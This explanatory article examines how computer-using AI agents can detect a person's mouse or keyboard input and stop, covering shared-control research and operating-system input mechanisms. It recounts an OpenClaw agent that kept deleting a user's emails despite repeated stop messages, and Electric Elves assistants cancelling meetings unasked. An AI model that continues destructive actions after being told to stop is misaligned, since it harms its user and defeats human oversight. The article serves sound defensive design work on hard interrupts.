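# Human physical override of computer-using agents: detecting input, stopping and resuming

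## How an agent and a person come to share one desktop

A computer-using agent is an AI system that completes tasks by observing a computer's interface and sending clicks, keystrokes or short programs to it. It can fill in a web form, copy figures from an invoice into a spreadsheet, or change a setting in an application that can only be controlled through its interface. Many people run such agents on the computer they are working at, so the agent and the person share one set of controls at the same time. Sooner or later the person reaches for the mouse while the agent is busy. Physical override means taking control through the mouse, keyboard or another input device, without asking the agent.

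Whether the agent then stops depends mostly on the ordinary software around the AI model.

### The agent loop

The agent works in a cycle. A program captures the screen and sends the image to the model with the task. The model returns a request, such as a click at certain coordinates or a line of text to type. The program carries out the request, captures the screen again and sends the new image back. This continues until the model returns an answer with no request or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

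Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the reference page for developers who build on its Claude models, lists 17 kinds of request the model can make, including taking a screenshot, clicking, dragging, scrolling and typing. Partway through the page's sample task, saving a picture of a cat to the desktop, the model might return a left click at position (512, 742) followed by a request for a screenshot. Nothing happens on the screen until the developer's program moves the pointer and presses the button. OpenAI likewise says that when a request from one of its models has the status "completed", the model has finished generating it but the developer's application has yet to execute it.

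The program that does this work, the harness, captures the screen, runs the model's actions and enforces limits. OpenAI's *Computer use*, an older guide, compares it to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse". The difference between model and harness matters for stopping because nobody can predict with certainty what a model will output next, while the harness is conventional code that a programmer can read, test and change. Every action has to pass through the harness, so the harness can also block it. It does this at a checkpoint called the input gate, which an override closes.

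The harness in a real product has several parts. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), an open design for agents that run on people's own machines, puts three layers between the model and the operating system: a runtime that executes the model's programs, a library of device commands, and a driver that turns those commands into native input. A stop can act at any of these layers while the model is still computing its next output.

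A computer-using agent can now take many actions before its model sees the screen again. Claude models often return several actions together, which the harness runs in order, and OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs that contain many actions, with loops and conditions. On 82 tasks from OSWorld-v2, a benchmark of desktop work, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra made 102.1 model calls per task when it could return only batches of clicks and keystrokes, and 33.5 under their full design, in which it writes programs. One of those programs, 64 lines long, updated the status of 29 sales leads in a single call. If a person touches the mouse while the program is updating the twelfth lead, the model receives no new information until the program ends, so only the harness can react.

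### One pointer, one focus, one clipboard

Benchmarks give the agent a machine to itself. Zhou and colleagues point out that on a person's own computer, the agent cannot assume that it alone controls the pointer, the keyboard or the focused window.

Desktop operating systems developed around one person using one set of controls. There is normally one pointer, and there is one keyboard focus, which determines the window that receives keystrokes. Microsoft's *Keyboard Input Overview* explains that Windows shares a single keyboard among all windows by shifting the focus from one to another. There is usually one clipboard too, so an agent that copies a customer number overwrites the paragraph the person cut a moment earlier.

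Clicks and keystrokes from software take the same path as the person's own. A Windows program can send them with the SendInput function. Microsoft's *How do I simulate input without SendInput?* (2010) responds to a programmer who wanted several applications to hold the focus at once, each for a different user, and asked how to simulate only part of what SendInput does. It discourages the idea because SendInput uses the same mechanism as the keyboard and mouse drivers, at the bottom of the input stack, before higher layers determine which window will receive the input.

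Suppose a woman is writing a chat message while an agent fills in a purchase form in the browser window next to it. The model has returned three actions: click the "Description" field, type "A4 paper, 10 boxes", and take a screenshot. The harness waits a few seconds after each action so that the page can update. She has written "Meet me at the" when the harness clicks the field. The focus moves to the browser, and her next word, "station", goes into the form. She notices, clicks back into the chat window and puts the cursor at the end of her sentence. When the wait ends, the harness types its text there. Her message now reads "Meet me at the A4 paper, 10 boxes", and the form's description field contains "station". If the model had also included a press of the Enter key, the message might already have been sent to her colleague.

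Every action in this scene succeeds, so Anthropic's instruction to developers to abandon the rest of a batch if one action fails does not apply. The click hits the field, and the "type" action only has to send text to the current keyboard focus, which it does. The harness reports "OK" for both. The model can detect the mix-up only from the screenshot, and may still treat "station" as its own typing error.

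On Windows, the agent's text stays in one piece if the harness sends it in a single SendInput call, because Microsoft specifies that the events in one call do not mix with the user's own input. If the harness makes a separate call for each letter, the user's letters can end up between the agent's.

### Four ways to intervene

A person can approve an action beforehand, send the agent a message, press a stop control, or simply use the mouse.

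When approval is required, the harness holds the proposed action until the person agrees to it. Under OpenAI's older guide, the agent should ask immediately before it deletes data, sends a message in the person's name or confirms a payment. The person should take over entirely for the last step of a password change, while permission in the original request can be enough for a login or a file upload. Anthropic adds that the harness should check before each consequential action in a batch, since one batch can complete a multistep operation. These rules are a reasonable defence against an unwanted purchase, but they cover only the dangers that someone foresaw. They would not have helped the woman with the chat message, because hardly anyone would want an agent to ask permission before typing "A4 paper" into a purchase form.

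A person can send a message while the agent is working, but the message takes effect through the model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a message typed mid-task waits in a queue until the current tool calls (the requests that the harness is carrying out) have finished. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* documents a separate key, Esc, for interrupting the turn. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines and can instruct through chat apps, works similarly by default. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, an ordinary message does not interrupt a running tool call, and if several calls are running in parallel, the message waits for all of them. OpenClaw handles stop commands differently from ordinary messages, and its documentation warns that sending a plain-language request to stop does not confirm that the work has stopped.

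In February 2026, messages failed to stop an OpenClaw agent used by Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta. She had asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. Willison (2026) reproduced her account and described her screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01 and to stop at 6:02, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands to delete mail. Yue ran to the Mac mini it was running on and, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), terminated it there. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while the database's description mentions only an attempt to delete them.

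Yue traced the failure to compaction, the step in which a harness shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limits. Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which dropped her instruction to wait for approval. That instruction existed only as text in the conversation, and nothing in the harness enforced it. The screenshot does not show whether her later messages were stuck in a queue or reached the model without effect, since both would have looked the same from her phone.

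A stop control is a button, key or command that the harness handles itself. When Claude Code operates a Mac's screen, the system shows a notice that Esc will stop it. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* states that the key aborts the current action from anywhere on the desktop. But the person has to know that the control exists and remember it at the right moment.

Using the mouse requires no such knowledge, and it is probably what most people would do first on seeing strange text appear in their message. This is the physical override, and some products already respond to it. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that can also operate Mac applications, has an optional mode in which it works on a locked computer by unlocking it briefly behind a covered screen. OpenAI's *Computer Use* specifies that if Codex detects local keyboard or pointer input during that time, it relocks the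 Mac and pauses automatic unlocking until the person unlocks the machine by hand. The input is easy to interpret in this case, since nobody should be using a locked Mac, but on an unlocked desktop the person may only be moving the mouse out of the way.

### What makes an interrupt hard

A hard interrupt is a stop that the harness or operating system enforces regardless of what the model outputs. Once it takes effect, the agent yields, which means it stops sending input and leaves the person in control.

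A message to the model does not meet this definition, however urgent its wording. The harness has to deliver the message, which may not happen until the current action ends. The model then has to process it along with the rest of the conversation and output something other than another action. This may work most of the time, but an interrupt is for when the agent is already doing the wrong thing, which is when there is least reason to rely on the model's next output.

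An interrupt is soft if the harness would still execute the model's next click after the person has asked for a stop. A stop button that only sends the word "stop" to the model is a soft interrupt, just like a typed message.

The same test applies to the mouse. A hard interrupt is the harness's response to a physical override, which is an action by a person. If the harness does not detect human input, grabbing the mouse only adds events to the shared stream, as happened when the woman clicked back into her chat window. Yue's agent was deleting mail through typed commands and did not use the pointer, so wiggling the mouse on the Mac mini would not have stopped it unless the harness was set up to stop the agent when the mouse moved.

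A hard interrupt does not guarantee that all activity ends, because it blocks new actions but may not stop those already started. According to OpenClaw, interrupting the agent while it waits for a background command ends the wait but leaves the command running.

### Foreground, background and separate sessions

How often a person and an agent interfere with each other depends on where the agent acts. *Computer-Use 2.0* (Bonacci, DuPont and Wendt, 2026), an account by a company that builds input software for agents, reports that early agents took over the system's pointer and keyboard, so anyone running one on a laptop had to wait for it to finish. Developers responded by moving agents into virtual machines. In April 2026, Codex began to operate windows in the background while the person kept using the same desktop.

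All three arrangements were in use in 2026. Under foreground control, the agent uses the person's own pointer and focused window, as Codex does on Windows according to jxnl.co's *three ways codex can use a computer* (2026). Under background control, it acts on a chosen window without moving the pointer or changing the focus, as Codex does on a Mac. In a separate session, the agent has its own desktop. *UFO2* (2025), a Windows system, runs the agent in a virtual desktop inside a movable window while the person keeps the main desktop.

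Background control and separate sessions would each have prevented the woman's garbled message, but people would still need a way to override the agent. The harness that Zhou and colleagues built prefers background methods, but when those fail, it coordinates with the user and then works in the foreground. Bonacci and colleagues describe a driver that, as a last resort, raises the target window for a few milliseconds to deliver a click. On Wayland, a display system for Linux, Cua has the same driver block some background keystrokes because they might reach the wrong application. A person may also want to stop an agent because it is ordering the wrong thing, even if it is nowhere near their pointer.

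An override follows the same steps in every arrangement. The harness has to distinguish a person's input from injected input, meaning clicks or keystrokes that software created, and decide whether the person meant to take control. It then has to stop the agent, perhaps after the agent has clicked on a field but before it has entered the text. When the person has finished, the agent has to resume work on a purchase form that describes the goods as "station".

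## What research on shared control says about who should act

The woman's chat message went wrong because she and the agent were both typing and no rule determined whose turn it was. Researchers in human-computer interaction and robotics have worked on such rules for decades, mostly for calendars, cars and wheelchairs. In what they call mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the software may take the lead. The person can start a task and let the software finish it, or the software can suggest a step unprompted for the person to accept, correct or dismiss.

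### The dispute over software agents

The idea grew out of an argument about whether software should take the lead. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) contains excerpts from debates between Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes at two conferences that year. Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, argued for direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects and change them in small, reversible steps with immediate feedback. Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, argued for software agents, which learn a user's preferences and act while the user does other things.

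Shneiderman's best argument was that people can take responsibility for what a computer does if they can predict the effect of each action, and that agents take away this ability. When asked about cockpits and medical systems, he replied that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do in an emergency tend to disengage it, even when it might help, because under pressure people can only do what they have rehearsed.

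Maes argued that past a certain load people have to delegate, however good the interface is. She would not repair her own car engine, for example, even if the car had a perfect interface for it. In the 1970s a typical computer held only what its one user had put there, but by 1997 it gave access to a constantly changing network, and many users had no training. One of her group's systems, Kasbah, let a student tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD for $12, to go no lower than $9, and to take up to two months. The student set these limits and left the haggling to the agent. Maes accepted that loss of control, but she also held that users must never feel out of control and must be able to bypass the agent.

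Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes described an agent as something that works with an application just as the user does, which fits today's computer-using agents well. But she deliberately chose tasks in which mistakes did little harm, such as recommending a web page. Mistakes can do more harm when an agent buys paper or deletes mail, so Shneiderman's objection applies more strongly to such an agent. Designers built the interface it uses for small, visible steps, but when the agent changes 29 sales records in one go, a person watching can't follow the individual steps and has no time to predict them.

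### LookOut: act, ask or do nothing

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research thought that designers should combine the two approaches. His 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out 12 principles and illustrated them with LookOut, an assistant that worked inside the Outlook mail program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to look at the calendar or schedule a meeting. It used a text classifier that the developers had first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

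LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, though the user could still start it by clicking an icon. In the middle range, it asked whether to help. When the probability was high, it opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct and save. The two cut-offs depended on the benefits and harms of each outcome, including the disruption to someone concentrating on other work, and users could also set them directly. When a message was vague about the date, LookOut showed the whole week instead of guessing an hour. It also waited before offering anything, and longer after a long message, because Horvitz had found that people wanted time to read first.

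Two of the principles bear on stopping. The sixth is to provide efficient ways to start or terminate a service directly, because a system acting under uncertainty will sometimes choose badly. The seventh is to limit the harm from wrong guesses, partly by giving people natural gestures for refusing. A LookOut user could refuse by saying "go away" or by closing the message. Closing the message is an early precedent for physical override because the person carries on with their own work and the software treats that as a refusal.

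Weighing a user's refusal against LookOut's estimate of what the user wanted would make little sense, because the refusal is the best evidence that the estimate was wrong. The same is true for a computer-using agent.

LookOut's task was easier, though, because its worst mistake was usually an unwanted window, and the appointment remained a draft until the user saved it. Horvitz mainly considered whether a service should begin, and said little about one halfway through a long task.

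### Why steering can blend and a click cannot

Robotics research distinguishes shared control, in which the person and the computer are active at the same time, from traded control, in which they take turns. *A topology of shared control systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) quotes this distinction from Sheridan and Verplank's work on undersea robots.

The simplest way to share is to average. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, gives the standard formula for this linear blending, which in simplified notation is:

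u = K_h u_h + K_R u_R, with K_h + K_R = 1

Here u_h is the person's input, u_R is the automation's input, and the weights K determine how much each input counts. With equal weights, if a driver steers 10 degrees left and the automation steers 20 degrees left, the car steers 15 degrees left. Traded control is the extreme case in which one weight is 1 and the other is 0, so *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) treats it as blending with a step function. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) reports that blending has become the dominant method in shared-control applications because it is more flexible than switching.

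Shared control suits steering well. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) describes a steering wheel that the driver and the automation both exert force on. A motor pulls the wheel toward the recommended angle as if through a spring. The driver feels the pull and can follow it or push against it, and the position of the wheel steers the car. The spring must be stiff enough to help but weak enough for the driver to overpower without trouble. In an experiment the paper cites, by Griffiths and Gillespie, such a wheel improved lane-following by at least 30% and reduced the visual demand on drivers by about 29%.

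This works because a steering angle between two sensible ones is usually sensible too, and because the driver can feel a disagreement before the car has gone far. The first condition can fail even on the road because, as Trautman points out, the average of two safe trajectories may be unsafe. If a wheelchair user steers left of a pillar and the automation steers right, the average path runs into the pillar.

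Almost every choice on a desktop is like the pillar example. Suppose the person clicks "Cancel", 400 pixels from the left edge of the screen, while the agent clicks "Submit" at 600. The average click lands at 500, on empty space or perhaps on a third button, and no weighting produces a click that partly cancels. Keystrokes can't be averaged either, because no key is halfway between "s" and "A", and letting both streams of letters through produces the garbled message from the earlier example. A click also lacks the wheel's warning, because it is over by the time the person notices it, leaving nothing to push against. Pointer movement is a partial exception, since software could blend two movements while the pointer travels. But the movement still ends in a click that either happens or does not, and a harness can skip the movement by placing the pointer directly on the target.

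A person and an agent can still work on the same task. Abbink and colleagues (2018) accept that sharing can occur in plans and decisions, as when a wheelchair user's brain signals and the chair's software jointly determine the next turn. Similarly, a woman can correct the description on a purchase form and leave the remaining fields to the agent, so that they share the task while taking turns at the controls.

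Traded control has a poor record in some fields. The same paper lists the problems aviation has had with it, including loss of skill, loss of situational awareness and overreliance on the automation. It recommends traded control when the person has enough time to get back into the task and respond. A delay in taking over matters less on a desktop than in a cockpit, because a form usually stays on the screen when the agent stops, whereas an aircraft keeps flying. The person who grabs the mouse has also chosen when to take over, although they may not know what the agent has just done.

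When a person overrides a computer-using agent, the person should get full control, however confident the agent is. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded from a user study that the division of control should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user. That makes sense when the robot is helping with a movement the person has already begun, but it would make a bad rule for overrides because an agent may be very confident while typing into the wrong window.

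### Planning who decides, and for how long

Research on adjustable autonomy studies agents that vary how much they decide for themselves, typically by passing a decision to a person, and how to determine when control should change hands. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) show that simple rules for this can go badly wrong, as they found when they ran a system called Electric Elves in their own research group. Each member had a software assistant, Friday, that could reschedule meetings, order lunch or volunteer its user for a presentation.

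In the first version, Friday learned from examples when to ask its user a question. It then waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in a meeting room without hearing from the missing person's assistant. The developers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided alone. When Pynadath did not answer a question within the limit, his Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

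Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide and then the agent does. A further symbol, D, stands for a step that buys time, such as postponing the meeting. With slightly simplified notation, the expected value of giving the person a time T before the agent takes over is:

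∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

The function p(t) describes how likely the person is to answer at time t. Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W is the harm done by waiting. The integral covers the cases in which the person answers in time, and the second term covers those in which the agent decides at T. In these terms, the five-minute rule kept W low, but Friday's decisions about cancelling a meeting were so poor, and an error so harmful, that one longer postponement would have been better.

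The revised system planned such sequences around the clock for several months and made many thousands of these decisions, which the researchers considered consistently sensible. Users still wanted guarantees, so the team added constraints that let a user forbid or require particular actions, whatever the calculation recommended. A hard interrupt rests on similar reasoning, since even people who were content with the agent's planning wanted some limits that it could not override.

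A physical override is a transfer of control to the person (H) that the agent did not plan. Waiting afterwards often does close to no harm, since a purchase form can sit half-finished until the afternoon, while acting too soon may put text into someone's message again. Under the formula, those values favour leaving control with the person for as long as they want it. The result changes when delay would do more harm, for example when an airline is holding a fare for another ten minutes.

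### When people step in

The Electric Elves team had to estimate how its users would respond. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, February 2026) records when people actually intervene. Twenty participants aged 20 to 30 each completed 20 web tasks with an agent in Chrome. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and the participants chose the other ten. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, highlighted each action before carrying it out, and the participant could let it proceed, pause it or take over at any point.

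The agent took an average of 7.1 steps on each standard task and the person took 1.6. On tasks people chose for themselves, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. These averages imply about 500 human steps over the 400 tasks, although the paper's introduction gives 1,476. People stepped in when the agent chose the wrong element, got stuck in a loop, or could not operate a dropdown or a captcha. Some realized they had a preference, such as for a brand of toothpaste, only when they saw the agent go against it. Others stopped the agent before it acted because they feared a mistake they could not undo.

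Guo and colleagues described each participant with four measures. Frequency is the number of interventions divided by all steps in the task. Intervention intensity is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps. It was about 22% on standard tasks and 16% on the others. Position is how far through the task the human steps fell. The handback rate is the share of interventions after which the agent acted again.

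A clustering algorithm then sorted the participants into four types. "Takeover" users intervened rarely and late, and tended to finish the task themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and alternated with the agent. "Collaborative" users made short corrections earlier in the task and consistently gave control back, while "hands-off" users let the agent run. The researchers set the number of groups at four, and with only 20 participants, another sample might divide differently. The contrast between takeover and collaborative users is still useful for designing an override. A person who grabs the mouse may intend to finish the task or just to fix one thing. The harness can yield without determining which, and the difference matters only once the person has finished.

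The researchers also trained models to predict, before each agent step, whether the person would intervene. The paper reports an improvement of 61.4 to 63.4% over the untrained versions, meaning percentage points. The better model, a version of Google's Gemma, went from predicting 23.9% of steps correctly to 85.3%. But people left the agent alone at 85.3% of the test steps, so a program that never predicted an intervention would have scored the same. Of the 37 steps at which people intervened, the trained Gemma identified eight, and it raised eight false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples in its instructions and time to reason, identified 21 of the 37 but raised 74 false alarms. Newer models may do better, but some of these interventions came from preferences that the participants had not yet noticed they had, which would limit any predictor.

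Users nevertheless rated an agent with a predictor more highly. Guo and colleagues built one into a new version of the browser extension, which asked for help only when it expected an intervention. Sixteen people tried it, and their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than those for the earlier version over six questions. The average rating for whether the agent had saved them time rose from a neutral 4.05 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The group was small, however, and 12 of its members were new to the study and had never used the earlier version. The ratings suggest that people like to be asked less often, but not that such prompts could replace the freedom to step in at any time. A predictor that catches eight of 37 interventions would leave people no chance to step in at the other 29.

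### Interventions that the agent requests

In their paper on steering, Abbink and colleagues distinguish adaptive automation, in which the system decides when to change its level of control, from adaptable automation, in which the person decides. LookOut's questions, Friday's requests and the browser extension's prompts are adaptive, while a physical override is adaptable.

Microsoft sells the adaptive kind to businesses in Copilot Studio, where a computer-using agent that lacks information or needs confirmation can email a human reviewer. If nobody replies, the run stays paused until the time limit expires and then stops, which is a safer ending than Friday's. But Microsoft warns customers not to rely on these requests as a fail-safe. Because they come from "probabilistic AI model behavior", they may fail to appear when a person would want a pause, or appear when no pause is necessary. Microsoft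 adds in its FAQ that the requests do not guarantee that the agent will follow a customer's own rules, and recommends separate controls such as restricted accounts and lists of permitted sites.

The warning would make sense even for a much better model. An agent asks for help when its model detects a problem, but in the purchase-form example every action had succeeded, so there was no problem for the model to detect. Hidden instructions on a web page, which Microsoft also warns about, could influence the model's output and might suppress a request for help.

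The one advantage of requests over the mouse is that they can reach a reviewer who is not looking at the screen. An override needs someone who is watching, and people who supervise machines do not watch reliably. A sensible product therefore offers both, but only the override can work as a hard interrupt.

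## Telling a person's input from the agent's own

The harness in the chat-message example did not check whether clicks came from the woman or the agent. Windows, macOS and Linux all keep some record of where an event came from, but that record generally identifies a device or a program, so a harness has to infer from it whether a person was acting.

### The path of a click

When someone presses a mouse button on a Mac, the mouse's driver creates a low-level event and puts it in the queue of the window server, the system program that manages windows and the pointer. The window server turns it into a Quartz event, adds information and sends it to the right application. Apple's *CGEvent* reference page explains that other programs can observe these events at several points along the way by installing an event tap.

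Clicks made by software join this stream partway along. As Bonacci (2026), in *Inside macOS window internals*, describes, the ordinary posting function puts a click into the same stream as the physical mouse, and the pointer jumps to the click's coordinates as a side effect. After that, both kinds of click take the same route. (An event sent straight to one application's process skips the shared stream, so a detector placed there may never see it.)

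Other systems have a similar layout. On Windows, software adds events through Microsoft's SendInput function. Linux gives each physical device its own file, such as /dev/input/event0. Under Wayland, a program called the compositor merges events from these devices with any that software has sent through a separate channel, then passes the result to applications. The libei library provides such a channel, and its *EI Protocol documentation* notes that the compositor can tell emulated events from real ones but applications cannot.

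A harness can monitor the input devices before the person's and the agent's events merge into one stream, or use a label that stays attached to each event afterwards.

### Windows hooks and raw input

On Windows, a harness can install a low-level mouse hook, a function that the system calls whenever a mouse event is about to enter an application's queue. Each call includes the pointer's position, the time and a set of flags. According to Microsoft's *MSLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)*, the flag LLMHF_INJECTED marks an event that software injected. Another flag, LLMHF_LOWER_IL_INJECTED, shows whether the sending program ran at a lower integrity level, which is Windows's measure of how much it trusts a running program. This second flag is useful for security but does not help identify a person's input.

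The hook is fragile because Windows waits for it to finish. The system runs it on the thread that installed it (a thread is one of the sequences of instructions a program can run side by side). Since Windows 10 version 1709, the time limit has been at most 1,000 milliseconds, according to Microsoft's *LowLevelMouseProc function*. If the hook takes too long, Windows 7 and later versions remove it, and the application cannot detect the removal. The same applies to keyboard hooks, according to Microsoft's *LowLevelKeyboardProc callback function*.

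Suppose a harness runs the hook and compresses screenshots on the same thread, and one screenshot takes 1.2 seconds on a busy computer. If the person moves the mouse during that time, the hook does not respond and Windows removes it. The harness then receives no more mouse events, just as if nobody were touching the mouse, so the agent would carry on even if the person kept moving the mouse.

Microsoft recommends running the hook on its own thread, which should pass the work to another thread and return immediately. In most cases, it recommends using raw input instead, which reports device activity without making the system wait for a reply. A program can receive raw input even when it is not in the foreground, according to Microsoft's *RAWINPUTDEVICE structure (winuser.h)*. Each report can include a handle identifying the device, but Microsoft's *RAWINPUTHEADER structure (winuser.h)* notes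 that the handle can be zero when the input comes from a precision touchpad, a type common on laptops. A harness that ignored every event with a zero handle could therefore ignore a person using the touchpad.

### macOS event taps and their blind spots

A macOS event tap can listen to events or filter them. The events carry more detail about their origin than the Windows flags do. The fields in Apple's *CGEventField* include the ID of the process that created the event, up to 64 bits of data chosen by the sender, and the ID of a source state.

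macOS records which keys and buttons are down in tables called source states. Apple's *CGEventSourceStateID* distinguishes a table for hardware from one that combines all event sources posting to the user's login session. Using functions listed in Apple's *CGEventSource*, a program can also check how long ago the last event of a given type occurred for a particular source state. This gives a harness a rough check on hardware activity that does not depend on its event tap. It does not prove that a person provided the input, because Apple tells the makers of certain software drivers to use the hardware table too.

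A person's input can also disappear before it reaches the harness. The older macOS functions for creating input could suppress hardware events afterwards, by default for 0.25 seconds, according to Apple's *CGSetLocalEventsSuppressionInterval(_:)*. *Re: Problem in simulating the events*, a message on an Apple developer mailing list, reports that when software pressed the left mouse button with one of these functions, macOS by default disabled the physical mouse until the software released the button.

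Current functions do not normally suppress hardware input after an ordinary click or keystroke. But a similar delay follows when a program warps the pointer (places it directly at new coordinates). colincornaby.me's *Mac games and cursor warping weirdness* (2023) reports that macOS then ignores the mouse for 0.25 seconds, leaving the pointer stuck. If a harness warped the pointer every 0.2 seconds, a person trying to take over might be unable to move it at all. Developers can change the suppression interval, and anyone building an agent should test for this problem.

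Secure Input hides the keyboard to protect passwords. *Finding the app/process that's using Secure Input* explains that when someone types a password, macOS lets only the frontmost application read the keystrokes, even if the user has given another application permission. Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, contains code to turn this protection on for password fields. Sometimes the protection stays on by mistake after the person has moved to another window, and the harness can then see mouse input but not keyboard input.

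Software can at least detect when Secure Input is on. Keyboard Maestro, an automation tool for the Mac, warns its users when this happens and tries to identify the responsible program, though it may identify the wrong one. An agent's safest response is to pause until Secure Input ends, since it shouldn't interrupt a person typing a password anyway.

### Linux devices and browser events

Linux gives each input device its own file, so a harness with permission to read these files can watch the physical mouse separately from the agent's input. This works less well if software has created a virtual device through the kernel module uinput, because such devices are effectively identical to physical ones, according to the libei project's overview. If the agent sends its input through uinput, the harness can exclude the agent's virtual device, but it may still mistake another program's virtual mouse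 for a real one.

Programs on the older X display system can emulate input through XTEST, but libei's developers think it offers no useful way to separate or control that input. Their library gives each sending program its own set of devices, so the compositor can always identify which program sent the input. The compositor can show a warning while emulated input is active, discard that input when a password prompt has focus, or pause all emulated devices when the screen is locked.

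A compositor could do the same when a person touches the mouse. The detector would work better there than in the harness, because the compositor receives both streams before they merge and can discard the agent's events even if the harness has frozen. The interrupt would then be part of the operating system, but each desktop's compositor would have to support it.

Browser events have a property called isTrusted. JetBrains' *isTrusted*, which reproduces the text of a standard web reference, defines it as true for events that the browser generated and false for those that a script dispatched. A browser extension could use it to separate its own scripted clicks from the person's. But the browser also sets it to true for some events that a program causes, such as the focus event when a script moves the focus to a field. And if an agent works through the system pointer, the browser receives its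 clicks in the same way as a person's. The property therefore shows that an event came through the browser's normal input handling, but not that a person caused it.

### Three detection rules

The simplest way for a harness to turn these signals into a decision is the physical-only rule, which accepts an event as human only if the system marks it as coming from hardware. pkg.go.dev's *intervention* (2026), the documentation for an open-source package, describes a monitor that uses this rule. It records recent physical input and indicates whether the harness should hold back its actions for a set quiet period. The rule suits a person sitting at the computer with an ordinary mouse, and macros and other automation don't trigger it.

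Under the tagging rule, the harness instead marks its own events and treats all others as human. On Windows, the mark can go in the extra-information field of each mouse event. On a Mac, a program can call *CGEventSourceSetUserData* once to set the 64 bits of sender's data on every event from a given source. With libei, the agent's separate devices serve as the mark, provided the compositor does the checking.

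The procedure is short:

1. At the start of a session, choose a random number as the tag and start the detector.
2. Attach the tag to every pointer or keyboard event the agent sends, and add the event to a list of those awaiting confirmation.
3. When the detector receives an event, check its tag.
4. If the tag and the event match an entry on the list, remove the entry and take no further action.
5. If they do not match, treat the event as human and check whether it is enough to count as an override. If it is, close the input gate.
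6. If an entry is still on the list after a short deadline, assume that the detector has failed and close the gate.

Suppose the harness sends a tagged click to the "Description" field, and 40 milliseconds later the detector receives the click and removes it from the list of expected events. The detector then receives the letter "s" with no tag. Because the harness did not send that letter, it holds back the text it was about to type, "A4 paper, 10 boxes", regardless of which device the letter came from.

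A program that changes keystrokes on their way to an application may replace a tagged event with an untagged one, and the harness will then mistake the agent's typing for a person's. The same happens if the model's code starts another automation tool that sends input without the tag. Both errors cause a false yield, in which the agent stops although nobody wanted control. If another program uses the same tag, the harness may instead treat that program's input as the agent's own, so it should choose a new tag for each session. The tag is meant to prevent confusion between cooperating programs, and developers should not rely on it for protection against a hostile one.

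The pointer rule needs no labels. The harness records where it left the pointer and checks the position before its next action. If it left the pointer at (512, 742) and finds it at (498, 760), it treats this as human input. The check is easy to write and still works when an event hook has failed. But it can't detect typing, a click without movement, or a pointer that moves and returns between checks. It would have missed the woman typing "station" into the purchase form and detected only her later attempt to get back to the chat window.

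The pointer rule also raises false alarms. Some games keep moving the pointer back to the centre of the window, and rounding errors of a pixel or two can occur when the harness shrinks a screenshot. Ignoring small differences prevents the false alarms from rounding but also misses small movements by the person.

Here is how each rule would usually respond:

| What happens | Physical-only rule | Tagging rule | Pointer rule |
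|---|---|---|---|
| A person moves a USB mouse | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| A person types on a USB keyboard | Detects it | Detects it | Misses it |
| A person clicks by voice | Often misses it | Detects it | Detects it only if the pointer moves |
| A person types through remote-control software | Often misses it | Detects it | Misses it |
| A scheduled macro types text | Correctly ignores it | False yield | Correctly ignores it |

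The tagging rule is the best default because it usually errs by stopping an agent that could have continued, whereas the physical-only rule prevents some people from ever taking over. The pointer rule is worth adding as a cross-check.

### When a person's input arrives through software

When a person taps a key on an on-screen keyboard, a program creates the key event. In 2004 Jérome Foucher, a programmer who had built such a keyboard for a touchscreen kiosk, found that the second of two quick taps disappeared. Budd (2004), replying on an Apple mailing list, suggested that macOS was suppressing local input after each synthetic key press. If he was right, macOS was treating the user's key press as a program's and ignoring the user's next tap. The physical-only rule makes much the same mistake by treating on-screen key presses as a program's.

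Voice and eye control also turn a person's actions into input events generated by software. For example, a man who operates his computer by speech might see the agent typing into the wrong window and say "click Cancel". His speech program then sends a click that Windows flags as injected. A harness using the physical-only rule ignores the click, and the agent keeps typing. If he can't use a mouse, the rule leaves him with no physical override.

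Keystrokes that a person types on a physical keyboard can reach an application as events sent by software. Apple designed event taps partly to support assistive software, and its *Quartz Event Services* gives the example of a program for someone with a language impairment. The program intercepts the person's keystrokes, checks and reads back each word, and posts the keystrokes to the application only when the person accepts them.

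Windows has a documented function that returns the origin of an input message. According to Microsoft's list of origins, the result "hardware" also covers input from programs with the UIAccess attribute, which exists for assistive tools. This helps disabled users whose software was built with the attribute. But if the agent's own input software has UIAccess, the agent's clicks also count as hardware, and a harness could mistake them for a person's.

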